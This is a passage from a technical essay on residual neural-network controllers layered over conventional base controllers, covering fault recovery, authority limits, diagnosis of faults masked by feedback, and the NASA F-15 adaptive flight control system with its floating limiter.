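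The table covers moderate faults. Under some of the most severe ones, the Ant and the Humanoid did worse with the residual than without it. The team attributes this to the faults upsetting the whole body's balance, which joint-by-joint corrections can't restore. Because low reward opens the gate, the correction presumably had close to its full authority while it was doing harm.

The gate could help with diagnosis. The paper proposes tracking the average squared size of the correction, because a lasting rise means the base no longer fits the robot. An engineer who plots this number can see roughly when a fault began, even if the robot still walks well. The number doesn't show what the fault is, though, and a muddy field might raise it as much as a failing motor would.

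A further step in the design would undo some of this benefit. If a fault persists, the software replaces the correction with a fixed linear formula fitted to it. The residual can then go idle again until the next fault. But the formula has no gate, and the indicator returns to normal even though the motor is still weak.

One rival method in the tests estimates the type and severity of the fault from recent motion, and an engineer can read that estimate. It must be trained on labelled examples of faults. It beat the residual on HalfCheetah with weak motors and with damped joints, but on the Humanoid it did worse than the frozen policy under all three faults.

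### Authority that rises as performance falls

*Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, by largely the same team, concentrates on how much influence the correction should have and in which direction. Its overall authority follows the formula

$$\gamma = \gamma_{\min} + k\,\frac{J^* - J}{J^* - J_{\min}}$$

up to a fixed maximum. Here *J* is recent performance, *J*\* its healthy level and *J*<sub>min</sub> its lowest level since the trouble began. If performance falls from 100 to 60 and then recovers to 80, the fraction goes from 1 to 0.5. A fall from 100 to only 95 also gives a fraction of 1 at its lowest point, so a mild fault can receive as much authority at its worst as a severe one. Joints with lasting errors get extra amplification, and fixed limits apply to each joint and to the correction as a whole.

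A second rule applies when the base command and the correction at a joint have opposite signs. The software then multiplies the correction by a factor κ below 1. For example, if the base command is +0.5, the correction is −0.2 and κ is 0.25, the correction shrinks to −0.05 and the joint receives 0.45 instead of 0.30.

This rule greatly affected recovery time. On a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, the team raised the body's mass by 15 percent in mid-run and counted the steps until the robot regained half of its lost performance. The frozen policy took 1,950 steps alone, 168 with the full method, and 3,367 with the full method minus the direction rule. Without that rule, a correction that stayed within its size limit made recovery slower than no correction at all, although the robot's total reward was still slightly higher.

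In another test, the team roughly doubled the friction and added the controls one at a time.

| Controls on the correction | Steps to regain half the loss |
|---|---|
| No correction | 4,500 or more |
| Correction without controls | 4,500 or more |
| Size limit | 3,834 |
| Size limit and direction rule | 448 |
| The same, with authority tied to performance | 409 |
| The same, with extra amplification for lagging joints | 189 |

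Tying authority to performance made little difference; the change from 448 to 409 is well within the variation between runs. Most of the effect came from the direction rule. This rule assumes that the base still pushes the right way after the fault, as the paper acknowledges. If a reversed sensor made the base push the wrong way, the rule would shrink the correction the robot needed.

Recovery was also faster on other simulated robots. The two-legged Cassie needed 142 steps to recover instead of 2,800 after a 40 percent rise in friction, and a humanoid carrying 15 percent more mass needed 116 instead of 298. On a physical arm with weakened actuators, the average recovery time fell from 498 to 401 steps over ten trials, with standard deviations of 244 and 186. The team ran only one trial on a physical wheeled robot and drew no quantitative conclusions from it.

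The Go1's results were weaker for reduced motor strength, the change most like a broken part. With its motors at 76 percent of normal strength, the robot took 3,962 steps to regain half of its lost performance. Under the most severe motor fault, it failed both with and without the residual. The team concludes that the correction speeds up recovery from faults the base can survive, but doesn't widen the range of those faults.

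### Average share and share in rare events

A residual like this makes up a tiny share of the command on average, which could make the system look more readable than it is during a fault. In a hypothetical example, a robot runs for 1,000 hours, 10 of them with a fault.

| | Healthy | With a fault | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Residual's share of the command | 0.1% | 25% | 0.35% |
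| Moments when the robot could fall | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Falls with the base alone | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Falls with the residual | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose that reruns of all 40 moments show that the residual prevented 22 falls and caused 2. It changed the outcome in 24 of the 40 moments, although its average share of the commands was about a third of one percent. The manufacturer could truthfully say that the base supplies more than 99 percent of the commands, but that figure would not help an investigator explain the ten falls, two of which would not have happened without the residual.

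The share during faults is a better measure, but only reruns like these show what the correction changed. Designers could report both numbers separately for normal and abnormal conditions.

### Does this carry over to readable bases?

In both designs, the base is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The results show that a gated residual can dominate during rare events, but they don't show whether a readable base keeps those events diagnosable.

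The gate and the direction rule need only the base's command, a record of healthy motion and a measure of performance, so engineers could put them around a PID loop or a set of rules instead of a learned base. The improvement would probably be smaller for some faults, because the integral term in a PID controller already counteracts a constant offset in a motor, while a frozen policy may have no such mechanism.

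The closest match is *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (2025). Its base is a cascade of PID loops tuned for a healthy drone, and a learned policy helps the drone hover when motors lose thrust. The policy can contribute at most 20 percent of the base command. A propeller's thrust grows roughly with the square of its speed, so if the cap applies to motor speed, a full correction raises thrust by 44 percent. That would make up for a motor that had lost about 31 percent of its thrust, and the PID loops would have to handle any further loss. As with the relative bounds on motor drives, the network can make its largest corrections when the base command is largest.

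A readable base also makes it easier to ask whether the network is necessary. *Tilt-Rotor Quadcopter with Learned Residual Control and Mode-Dependent State Estimation* (2026) adds a limited learned correction to a proportional-derivative controller, which on its own lets steady wind push the aircraft off position. In tests without real flights, the correction reduced the error by 44 percent in a wind of 1.5 metres per second and by 48 percent at 3.9 metres per second, which is 30 percent above the strongest wind in training. This is encouraging for an edge case, but engineers usually correct a steady offset with an integral term, which they can read.

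Some designs leave out the gate, and the network learns when to act. In *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a correction on top of a frozen policy for a robot hand with 16 joints. During training, they simulate six faults in the commands to a joint: locking, restricted range, dropped commands, reduced response, delay and constant bias. The trained controller receives no fault labels or signal to switch modes. They describe this as implicit adaptation, not explicit diagnosis.

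The network receives the difference between each joint's target and its measured position, and how that difference is changing. A delayed joint follows its commands late, while a biased one stays off target by a roughly constant amount. An engineer may therefore be able to identify the fault from logs of the same data, even though the controller doesn't output a diagnosis.

### Handing control back in unfamiliar states

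The opposite rule switches off the learned component when conditions are unfamiliar. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, applies it to simulated electricity grids. A learned policy sets the generators, batteries and other equipment by itself while conditions are familiar. Otherwise, an optimiser takes over and finds the cheapest settings for the current step within the grid's limits. The optimiser replaces the policy completely, so this isn't a residual design, but the same rule could be used to switch off a learned correction.

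To decide when conditions are unfamiliar, the software has several neural networks predict the policy's future rewards. Each prediction is a probability distribution, because loads and sunshine vary. A wide distribution on which all the networks agree means that the situation is risky but familiar. Disagreement between the networks means that they lack experience of it. The score for disagreement is

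$$U = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} W(P_b,\,P_*)^2$$

where *P*<sub>b</sub> is one of *B* predictions, *P*<sub>\*</sub> their average and *W* a distance between distributions. If the networks predicted single numbers, say 6, 10 and 14, the average would be 10 and the score (16 + 0 + 16)/3, or about 10.7. Predictions of 9, 10 and 11 would score about 0.7.

Zhang sets the threshold using simulated states in which the learned policy did much worse than a reference controller. With a tolerance of 10 percent, 90 percent of these states score at or above the threshold. The optimiser takes over whenever the score reaches the threshold.

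With this setting, the optimiser took over in 75.8 percent of the test episodes and removed 94.0 percent of the excess cost from violated grid limits in critical states. With a tolerance of 20 percent, it took over in 61.5 percent of episodes and removed 88.0 percent of that cost. Both takeover rates are high for a fallback, though the tests deliberately included abnormal conditions. In a separate test, a threshold that caught 95 percent of abnormal episodes also flagged 6 to 8 percent of normal ones.

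Standard statistical detectors separated abnormal episodes from normal ones nearly as well as the networks did, but the detectors' scores had little or no positive relation to how much damage an episode did. The disagreement score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with lost reward and 0.46 with the cost of violations, where 1 would be a perfect match. This makes the score useful, but some harmful episodes will still score low.

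After a handover, the commands are readable again, but the handover itself is harder to explain because the score comes from neural networks. The log can record that the score passed the threshold, but not why the networks' outputs differed.

The optimiser has to cope with whatever triggered the handover, and some of the anomalies on Zhang's list could make it fail too. If an attacker falsifies the voltage readings, the optimiser may receive the same false readings as the policy. If cables age and their impedance rises, the optimiser's model of the grid becomes wrong.

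### Correcting only where the base is unsure

Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, also use a threshold on uncertainty, but they measure the uncertainty of the base. Their bases are neural networks that imitate demonstrations. The robot adds the correction only when the base's uncertainty is above the threshold.

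One measure of uncertainty is the distance between the current state and the nearest one in the demonstrations, and another is how much the outputs of several copies of the base differ. In unfamiliar states, Zhang's rule removes the learned policy, whereas this one brings the correction in.

The restriction is temporary. The threshold shrinks during training according to

$$\tau = U_0\, e^{-n/D}$$

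where *U*<sub>0</sub> is its starting value, *n* the number of steps so far and *D* a constant. With *D* at 200,000, the threshold halves about every 139,000 steps. By a million steps it is below 1 percent of its starting value, and the correction acts almost everywhere.

Dodeja and colleagues tried keeping the threshold fixed, which preserves a region of the state space where only the base acts, but performance on their tasks stayed close to that of the base. Letting the threshold fall to a minimum above zero worked better, and letting it fall to zero, which removes that region, worked best.

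The method also depends on the base acting correctly when its estimated uncertainty is low. In two simulated kitchen tasks, the demonstrations included a lot of undirected play, so the base might not have learned what to do even in a state close to the data. The version that measured uncertainty by distance from the demonstrations did not improve on the base, but the version that used disagreement between copies of the base did better. A PID loop has no demonstrations or copies to compare, so engineers would need another sign of trouble, such as a tracking error outside its usual range.

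### What each rule costs

When performance drops, one of the two rules gives the network more authority, while the other may take it all away. The Go1 results give some idea of how much performance the robot could lose without the correction, because it would be left with only the frozen policy. The table shows performance late in the run as a percentage of its level before the change.

| Change to the robot | Frozen policy alone | With the residual |
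|---|---|---|
| 15 percent more mass | 100% | 104% |
| Friction 2.1 times normal | 93% | 97% |
| Motors at 76 percent strength | 43% | 67% |

After the first two changes, falling back to the base controller would slow the recovery but barely lower final performance. With weak motors, it would reduce performance by a third, from 67 to 43 percent. If the correction were switched off after the robot had adapted, this drop would be immediate.

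Sometimes a conventional controller can't cope with a fault at all. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) compares model predictive control with a fully learned controller on a simulated quadrotor whose thrusters have changed strength, with three of them losing 10 to 20 percent. The predictive controller had no information about the change and failed almost every test in which the researchers pushed the aircraft. The learned controller had never trained on this fault, but it recovered from considerable pushes. The researchers expect the predictive controller would do much better with an estimate of the failure.

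*Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) supplies such an estimate with a detection and diagnosis system that identifies the failed rotor. A predictive controller and a route planner use the result. With this system, a real quadrotor flew through cluttered rooms and forests after rotor failures. The rare event is labeled in the log and handled by a conventional controller, but only because engineers anticipated that particular failure.

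When a fault is one nobody anticipated, whether to fall back on the base controller depends largely on whether the machine can safely do less. A heating system can return to its schedule and a pump to its rated speed while someone investigates, so a readable fallback is usually worth some lost performance. A drone in the air has to keep flying with whatever thrust it has left. If its base controller can't do that, switching off the correction makes the commands readable but may crash the drone.

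## A rehabilitation robot: tracing an error to the base or the correction

Even when a machine can fall back safely on its base controller, someone still has to find out which part caused the problem. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control* (Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji, 2026) gives enough detail about one robot to attempt that diagnosis. The robot, which exists only in simulation, guides a patient's leg along a set path, using three cables to turn joints that represent the hip, knee and ankle.

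The base controller uses a model of the leg's masses and lengths to calculate the torque for each joint, and adds terms for the errors in position and speed. A neural network adds a correction of at most 5 newton-metres at the hip, 3 at the knee and 2 at the ankle. For the first four seconds of the main test, the leg behaved as if it were 10 percent heavier and longer than the model. Random torques then disturbed it for another four seconds. The correction reduced the average tracking error from 22.1 to 12.8 millimetres.

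The same network then had to follow a circular path it had not trained on. The error fell by 44.56 percent, from 21.7 to 12.1 millimetres, but joint-limit violations rose from 44 to 101. Each violation is one joint outside its permitted range at one sample, and the simulation takes a hundred samples per second, so the joints spent a total of about one second out of range in a ten-second run, up from less than half a second.

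### What the usage audit measured

Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji also audited how much of its authority the network used.

| Joint | Limit (newton-metres) | Largest correction | Fraction of the limit | Average correction as a share of the base's torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip | 5 | 4.86 | 0.972 | 11.9% |
| Knee | 3 | 0.92 | 0.307 | 7.8% |
| Ankle | 2 | 1.80 | 0.898 | 20.8% |

Only the hip correction came within 5 percent of its limit, and only for 0.02 seconds (0.200 percent of the run). The two researchers take this as support for the intended design, in which the base provides most of the control and the network compensates for what is left.

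The audit appears next to the results for the circular path, but the paper doesn't name the run it describes. The accompanying torque plots come from the main test, in which the base alone had 61 joint-limit violations and the corrected robot had none. If the audit describes that run too, it covers a run with no violations, so the 0.200 percent figure doesn't show what the network was doing during the 101 violations.

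The audit shows that the network's corrections were rarely large enough for the limit to restrict them. That is reassuring, but it also means that a somewhat looser limit would probably have produced nearly the same motion. The limit would matter more with a network whose output was often at the maximum.

The audit leaves out the direction of the correction and the leg's position at the time. In a later rerun of the circular path, all 102 violations were at the knee, the joint whose correction had used the smallest fraction of its limit in the audit. The target path itself reached the knee's lower limit of 2 degrees, where the leg is almost straight, at 166 samples. Even a small correction in the wrong direction there takes the knee out of range. At worst, the knee went 1.6 degrees beyond the limit, compared with 0.7 degrees for the base alone.

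An engineer can partly explain this without examining the network's weights. The training reward penalised tracking errors, large corrections and abrupt changes in the correction. It had no term for joint limits, so training rewarded staying within them only where doing so also improved tracking.

The researchers' choice of network is another part of the explanation. They later compared 23 saved versions on both paths under five sets of disturbances. The version they had used had an average error of 12.2 millimetres and 1,031 violations across the tests, while another had an error of 12.7 millimetres and no violations. They didn't keep the records of their choice, so the reason for it is now unknown.

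### A procedure for diagnosis

With suitable records, an investigator could work through a failure in four steps:

1. Log the base command and the correction separately, along with the measurements and the command that reached the actuator.
2. Find the earliest moment when any of these departed from its normal pattern.
3. Rerun the incident from just before that moment with the correction switched off.
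4. Change the network's inputs and the operating conditions one at a time, and see which changes remove the failure.

Even in a simulation, it can be hard to log the torque that a robot applies. This robot's logs contain the torque that the base and the network commanded, but Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji give two accounts of how the combined torque reaches the simulated leg. In one, it goes there directly. In the other, which they say they have confirmed, software first converts it into cable forces and can substitute zero if a cable would have to push. The leg may therefore have received a different torque from the one in the log, and an investigator who relied on the log could blame the network for a motion that the substitution caused.

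The search for the earliest departure relies on the order in which signals change. Suppose a sensor reading jumps at 2.0 seconds, the correction changes at 2.1, the base command at 2.4 and the knee leaves its range at 3.0. The base is unlikely to be the cause, because its command changed only after the correction had begun to move the leg. A slow fault may have no clear first moment. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) proposes watching for critical slowing down, in which a system close to instability takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. However, according to the same paper, a controller's constant feedback often makes it difficult to pinpoint the onset of instability from this sign alone.

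For the circular path, the rerun without the correction produced 47 violations, compared with 102 with it. These counts differ slightly from the original 44 and 101, and the researchers warn against mixing the two sets. The rerun shows that the correction increased the total number of violations, but we can't attribute exactly 55 to the correction and the other 47 to the base, because the leg moved differently in the two runs and the violations may have occurred at different moments.

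An engineer can also scale the correction down instead of switching it off. In a separate test, halving the correction increased the tracking error only from 7.2 to 7.7 millimetres, while the smallest distance from a joint limit grew from 6.3 to 7.3 degrees. If a failure fades steadily as the correction shrinks, the correction is probably involved, but if the failure stays the same, the engineer can look for the cause elsewhere.

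The two researchers also tried weakening only the knee correction on the circular path. Knee violations fell from 102 to 10, which confirms that the knee correction contributed to them. But 37 violations appeared at the ankle, where there had been none, and the tracking error rose from 12.1 to 17.5 millimetres. The joints move together, so a change at one can shift the failure to another.

Changing the operating conditions can be just as informative. In a version of the model that capped each cable's force, the correction was clearly useful with caps of at least 70 newtons but harmful with a cap of 50.

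| Force cap per cable | Error, base alone | Error, with correction | Violations, base alone | Violations, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 newtons | 20.6 mm | 13.2 mm | 0 | 0 |
| 70 newtons | 20.6 mm | 13.4 mm | 0 | 0 |
| 60 newtons | 22.5 mm | 22.8 mm | 48 | 0 |
| 50 newtons | 38.6 mm | 74.4 mm | 114 | 248 |

If a real robot's motors lost strength, the network would add the same kind of correction as before, but the correction might double the error. An investigator who reran the incident with motors at full strength would find that the correction helped, and would wrongly rule it out as a cause.

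Engineers can add a small test signal to the command of a running machine and see how the machine responds. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) describes a method for choosing this signal. In a simulated feedback loop, it identified the correct one of five models after 400 time steps, although each model's parameters differed from the next by only about half a percent. The method caps the signal's energy so that the test disturbs the system as little as possible. It assumes that the candidate models include the right one and are all linear, but a loop that contains a neural network is not linear.

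Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji also tested a disturbance observer, like the one on Kim and colleagues' robot arm. Its corrections are much easier to trace than the network's because an engineer can read its output directly as an estimated torque. The observer had a fifth of the network's authority. On a path resembling a walking motion, the error over the whole run was 25.0 millimetres with the base alone, 20.5 with the observer and 7.2 with the network. During the random disturbances, though, the observer's error was close to the network's, at 6.7 millimetres against 5.7.

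### Recomputing the base command from the log

Rerunning an incident requires a simulator. An engineer can't avoid this by feeding the logged measurements into a copy of the base controller and reading off its commands. Those commands don't show what the base would have done by itself, because the logged states result from both the base and the correction.

Suppose an arm should stay at position 0. The base commands −0.5 times the position, and each command moves the arm by that amount:

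$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.5\,x_t + r_t + d_t$$

Here *r* is the correction and *d* is an outside push. The arm starts at 0, and the network adds +1 at every step. The table shows the situation after three steps, without a push and with a steady push of −1.

| | Logged position | Base command recomputed from the log | Position with the base alone | Command with the base alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 1.75 | −0.875 | 0 | 0 |
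| Push of −1 | 0 | 0 | −1.75 | +0.875 |

Without a push, the correction is a mistake. The base's recomputed commands are large only because the base is counteracting the correction, and with the network off it would have had nothing to counteract. With the push, the correction is exactly right. The recomputed commands are then small, even though the base alone would have let the arm drift nearly two units away.

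Recomputing the base command is still useful for checking the software, its settings and the log. If the recomputed command differs from the logged one, at least one of these is wrong. For a base with an integral term, the engineer also needs the value the term had accumulated when the log began in order to do the recomputation.

To find out what the base would have done alone, the engineer has to let the arm move in response to the base's own commands, either in a simulator or in another trial on the machine. Engineers often add a learned correction because their model leaves something out. If the missing effect contributed to the failure, a simulator that uses the same model may not reproduce it. A reasonable first check is whether the simulator reproduces the failure with the correction on. If it doesn't, the run with the correction off is weak evidence of what the base would have done.

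### A fault behind a zero error

An integral term can make a faulty correction almost invisible. Suppose a pump has to run at 50 percent output to hold the pressure in a pipe. A proportional-integral controller (PID without the derivative term) sets the base command, and a network adds a correction based partly on the pump motor's temperature. If the temperature sensor fails and the network starts adding a constant 8 points, the integral term lowers the base command to 42, which returns the total to 50 and the pressure error to zero.

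The base command alone suggests a lighter load, but separate records of both commands distinguish this from other explanations.

| What has happened | Base command | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| The load is lighter | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| A faulty sensor misleads the network | 42 | +8 | 50 |
| The pump is worn and the network compensates | 50 | +8 | 58 |

The pressure is correct in all four cases. In the last case the base command is normal too, so an engineer who trusts the base and checks only its command will miss a worn pump. The total command is the best guide to the pump's condition, and the correction shows whether the network is adding anything. To check whether the 8 points come from the temperature sensor, the engineer can feed the network a normal temperature and see whether the correction disappears.

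Switching the correction off gives a misleading result at first. The output drops from 50 to 42 and the pressure falls. An operator might take this as proof that the pump needed the correction and switch it back on. After a short wait, the integral term would have brought the output back to 50, showing that the base works without the correction. Engineers can avoid the drop by adding the last correction to the integral term when they switch the correction off, but then the operator sees no change and may conclude that the correction was harmless.

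A fault in the other direction may stay hidden until the pump has to run near full output. If the network subtracts 8 points, the base settles at 58 and the pressure is again correct. Months later, demand rises and the pump has to run at 95 percent. The base would have to command 103 but stops at 100, so the pump gets 92 and the pressure falls. The record for that day shows the base controller at full output, which makes the pump seem too small.

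*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this effect long before learned controllers, warning that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its symptoms until the trend is beyond control. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) gives two examples involving conventional aircraft autopilots. In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached the limit of its control, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. On another flight, an autopilot kept an aircraft balanced while it leaked fuel from one side. A crew member noticed an odd fuel reading, the captain had the autopilot switched off, and the aircraft began to roll. The switch-off test worked in this case because the crew already suspected an imbalance.

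In both cases the autopilot was turning the control wheel in plain view, but nobody was watching for it. Norman's remedy is for the automation to report when it is compensating more than usual. A residual controller could do this with an alarm on the correction's average size, which *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* proposes as an indicator for its gated design. The alarm would be harder to set up on the leg robot because its network is always active, so engineers would first have to establish how large a correction is normal.

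Feedback also weakens the signs that automatic fault detectors rely on. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) makes this point about a laboratory helicopter under feedback control, although the detectors there, which compare the helicopter's behaviour with a model, still distinguished three faults. The same approach could work with a residual controller if the detector received the total command, because with only the base command it would treat every correction as a fault.

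### When the base controller's forecast no longer applies

A base that uses model predictive control forecasts at every step where the plant will go, assuming that the plant receives the controller's own commands. When it does, a gap between forecast and measurement could show an investigator when something went wrong. If a network adds a correction to those commands, the forecast is based on the wrong commands, and a gap may only reflect the correction.

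Suppose a cart is 10 metres from a wall and each command moves it by a chosen distance. The controller plans moves of −4, −3, −2 and −1, which would put the cart 6, 3, 1 and then 0 metres from the wall. The network adds +1 to the first move, and the cart ends up at 7.4 metres, 1.4 metres farther away than forecast. The engineer reruns the model for one step with the total command of −3 and gets 7 metres. The correction therefore accounts for 1 metre of the gap, and the remaining 0.4 must come from an error in the model, a disturbance or a bad measurement.

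This repair works for only one step of the forecast. Later positions depend on future corrections, which depend on where the cart will be, so the engineer has to run the network inside the model to predict them.

The same mismatch affects the controller's constraints. A plan that ends exactly at the wall satisfies the constraint, but if the network adds −1 to the final move, the cart hits the wall. Every recorded plan will still satisfy the constraint. The leg robot's circular path had a similar weakness, since it ran along the knee's limit and left no room for the correction. If the correction can't exceed 1 metre, engineers could have the controller plan to stop at least 1 metre from the wall, though this would reduce performance somewhat.

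Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Residual MPC*, built a controller of this kind for a humanoid robot that weighs about 25 kilograms. The predictive controller plans 12 steps ahead and replans 100 times a second. The network runs at the same rate and chooses a target position for each leg joint. A spring-like formula turns these targets into torques, and the software adds a tenth of them to the predictive controller's torques:

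$$\tau = \tau_{\text{MPC}} + 0.1\,\tau_{\text{residual}}$$

The factor of 0.1 scales the correction but does not cap it. The targets are relative to a default pose, so a network output of zero still pulls the legs towards that pose. To switch the correction off, an investigator must set the added torque to zero, not the network's output.

In simulation, the correction extended the range of speeds the robot could follow by about 78 percent forwards and backwards, 12 percent sideways and 9 percent in turning. It also stopped the robot's knees from colliding in fast turns, which the predictive controller's constraints didn't cover, and let the robot cross uneven ground after training only on flat ground. With a network trained without the predictive controller, the robot reached similar speeds, but it did so by tapping its feet rapidly and gliding. The base thus kept the gait recognisable, which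 should make faults easier to spot. On the real robot, the team tested walking forwards, sideways and turning, but avoided tests that might damage it, such as fast turns in which the knees could collide.

Jeon and colleagues examined direction as well as size, which the leg robot's audit didn't. They measured the angle between the base's torques, *b*, and the correction's torques, *r*, with

$$\cos\theta = \frac{b \cdot r}{\|b\|\,\|r\|}$$

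which is 1 when the network pushes the same way as the base and −1 when it pushes exactly the opposite way. Near the moments when a foot lands or lifts off, the network almost completely opposed the base. For this reason, the team compared the correction with the base's torque and not with the total. If the base orders 40 newton-metres and the correction is −30, the joint receives 10. A base command of 10 with no correction gives the same total, but in the first case the two parts are working hard against each other.

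The humanoid's landings also show how far a planned motion can differ from normal behaviour. The predictive controller requires the heel and toe to land together, but the combined controller seems to put them down one after the other. The planned landing was therefore wrong even while the robot walked well. After a fall, a gap between the planned and actual foot motion wouldn't by itself be evidence of a fault. An investigator would have to know how large the gap usually is at that point in the stride.

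The predictive controller's estimate of its own future cost may be more useful. The network receives this estimate, which jumps after a large push or when the model is badly wrong. Jeon and colleagues plan to study it as a measure of how far to trust the base. Logging it would take almost no extra effort, though the estimate would still mix errors in the model with the effects of earlier corrections.

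### Can operators do this?

These methods all require an engineer with good records and time to study them, but operators have to work from a display while the plant is running. A brief search found no experiment in which operators diagnosed faults under a learned or residual controller, although such experiments may exist.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) comes closest. It describes a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, in which two groups of participants dealt with alarms. Both groups had on-screen procedures, and one also had a box of suggestions, including a value that a learned policy proposed for a controller. Participants who accepted this value entered it by hand, so they knew what the learned policy had contributed to the command. An operator of a residual controller might not know this.

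Bainbridge's older observations give some reason for pessimism. She notes that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller can't prepare this way. She also argues that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. Otherwise they can't trace the decisions back to the point where they disagree. A readable base controller may meet that condition, but only for the base's part of the command.

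In a simple experiment with the pump, researchers could simulate the four conditions in the table, showing some operators only the pressure and the base command, and others the correction and the total as well. They could then count how many operators in each group found the faulty sensor and the worn pump, and measure how long they took.

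## Two aircraft: limited additions to flight controls

Pilots may have only seconds to work out what a controller is doing, and they can't stop the aircraft while they think. Two aircraft show how a limited addition to trusted flight controls can behave under those conditions. One, a NASA research aircraft, had added neural networks that learned during the flight. The other, the Boeing 737 MAX, had MCAS, which was ordinary code with nothing learned in it. MCAS is therefore evidence about limits and operators, but not about neural networks.

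### Three small networks on an F-15

In early 2006 NASA began flying the networks on a heavily modified F-15 fighter to see whether they could keep a damaged aircraft controllable. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe the base controller in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. The controller first converts the pilot's stick movements into the rotation that an aircraft with good handling would make. It then uses a simplified aerodynamic model to calculate how far to move each control surface, and a PID term corrects the difference between the desired and actual rotation.

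Three networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, add a correction to the commanded angular acceleration:

$$U_{\text{ad}} = w_1 b_1 + w_2 b_2 + \dots + w_n b_n$$

The *b*s are inputs such as the pilot's command, the PID term's output and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The *w*s are weights that the software adjusts in flight whenever the tracking error exceeds a threshold. These networks are much simpler than those in most residual controllers. The pitch network has seven weights, and adjusting several of them has the same effect as changing the base controller's gains.

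According to *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems*, the method reduces the error "without regard to knowing the cause". The networks can help before a pilot has identified the damage, but they don't identify it either, so fault masking is possible here too.

### Stopping a runaway command

The networks ran on a single computer with no backup, while the conventional control laws ran on four redundant ones. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues) explains that the engineers worried most about a hardover, a command that suddenly drives a control surface a long way and keeps it there. The project's pilot also required that switching the networks off change the aircraft's vertical acceleration by no more than 2 g and its sideways acceleration by no more than 0.5 g.

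The first safeguard disconnected the networks and returned to the conventional control laws if the aircraft's speed, acceleration, rotation or angle of attack left a permitted range. In a simulated pitch hardover, the software disconnected the networks at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the networks stayed connected, and the engineers judged the response unacceptable.

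They added a second safeguard, the floating limiter, which keeps a moving window around each of the networks' commands. The command can change at any speed inside the window, and the window follows it more slowly. If the command reaches the edge, the limiter slows it to the window's speed, stops the network from learning and starts a timer. The conventional laws take over if the command is still at the edge when the timer runs out, or immediately if it passes a fixed outer limit. In the same simulated hardovers, the floating limiter kept the peak acceleration to about 2.3 g.

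The published pitch settings were a window setting of 52 degrees per second squared, an outer limit of 300 and a timer of a tenth of a second. With the left tail surface frozen in its normal position, the window could eventually move by 90 degrees per second squared every second. If the window extends 52 on each side, a sudden hardover reaches only about 60, a fifth of the outer limit, before the limiter disconnects it. But an error that grows slightly more slowly than the window moves can reach 300 in a little over three seconds without ever touching the edge.

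The engineers allowed slow changes because an aircraft with a frozen control surface needs a large, lasting correction. If a slow change was wrong, the aircraft depended on the first safeguard and the pilot.

The limiter also needed information that a damaged aircraft might not have. Before any failure, the pitch window moved by only 1 unit per second, so the same slow error would have taken five minutes to reach the outer limit. After a failure, the window's speed depended on the failure's type and size. The limiter had this information in the tests because the crew selected each simulated failure from a menu. In a real emergency, something would first have to detect the damage and estimate how bad it was.

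### From a limit on commands to a limit on loads

Larson and colleagues did more than most designers of residual controllers to check what their limit meant for the aircraft. They simulated each demanding manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre produced 40 runs. They used a model of the airframe to calculate the load on each part, and did not fly conditions in which the load exceeded 80 percent of the design limit unless a rerun with a human pilot's recorded inputs brought the load down.

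In one simulation, the team destabilised the aircraft and then inserted a hardover. Without the floating limiter, acceleration peaked at 11 g and the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 percent of the design limit. With the limiter, acceleration peaked at about 2.5 g and the load stayed well below 80 percent of the design limit.

This check depends on the model of the airframe. Bomben and colleagues report that they had to adjust the model's limits after comparing it with flight measurements, and that the model was not accurate enough to use as an onboard safety monitor. In the 2006 flights, they aimed to keep loads below 70 percent of the design limit, but some loads on the ailerons (the wing surfaces that control roll) reached 84 percent.

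In simulations of the most severe failures, the limiter sometimes disconnected the networks too soon, within a few time steps after they were switched on. Larson and colleagues attribute this partly to the scripted stick movements, and found that using recorded inputs from a human pilot avoided the problem.

### What the pilots found

The team simulated two kinds of damage. One altered the automatic movement of the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. The other froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. With it frozen, pulling the stick back produces about half the expected pitching force and also rolls the aircraft.

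The networks clearly helped with the first kind. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured how close the aircraft was to instability. In one severe case with the networks off, the aircraft would have become unstable if the control loop's gain had fallen by about 18 percent. With the networks on, the gain could fall by about 44 percent before that happened.

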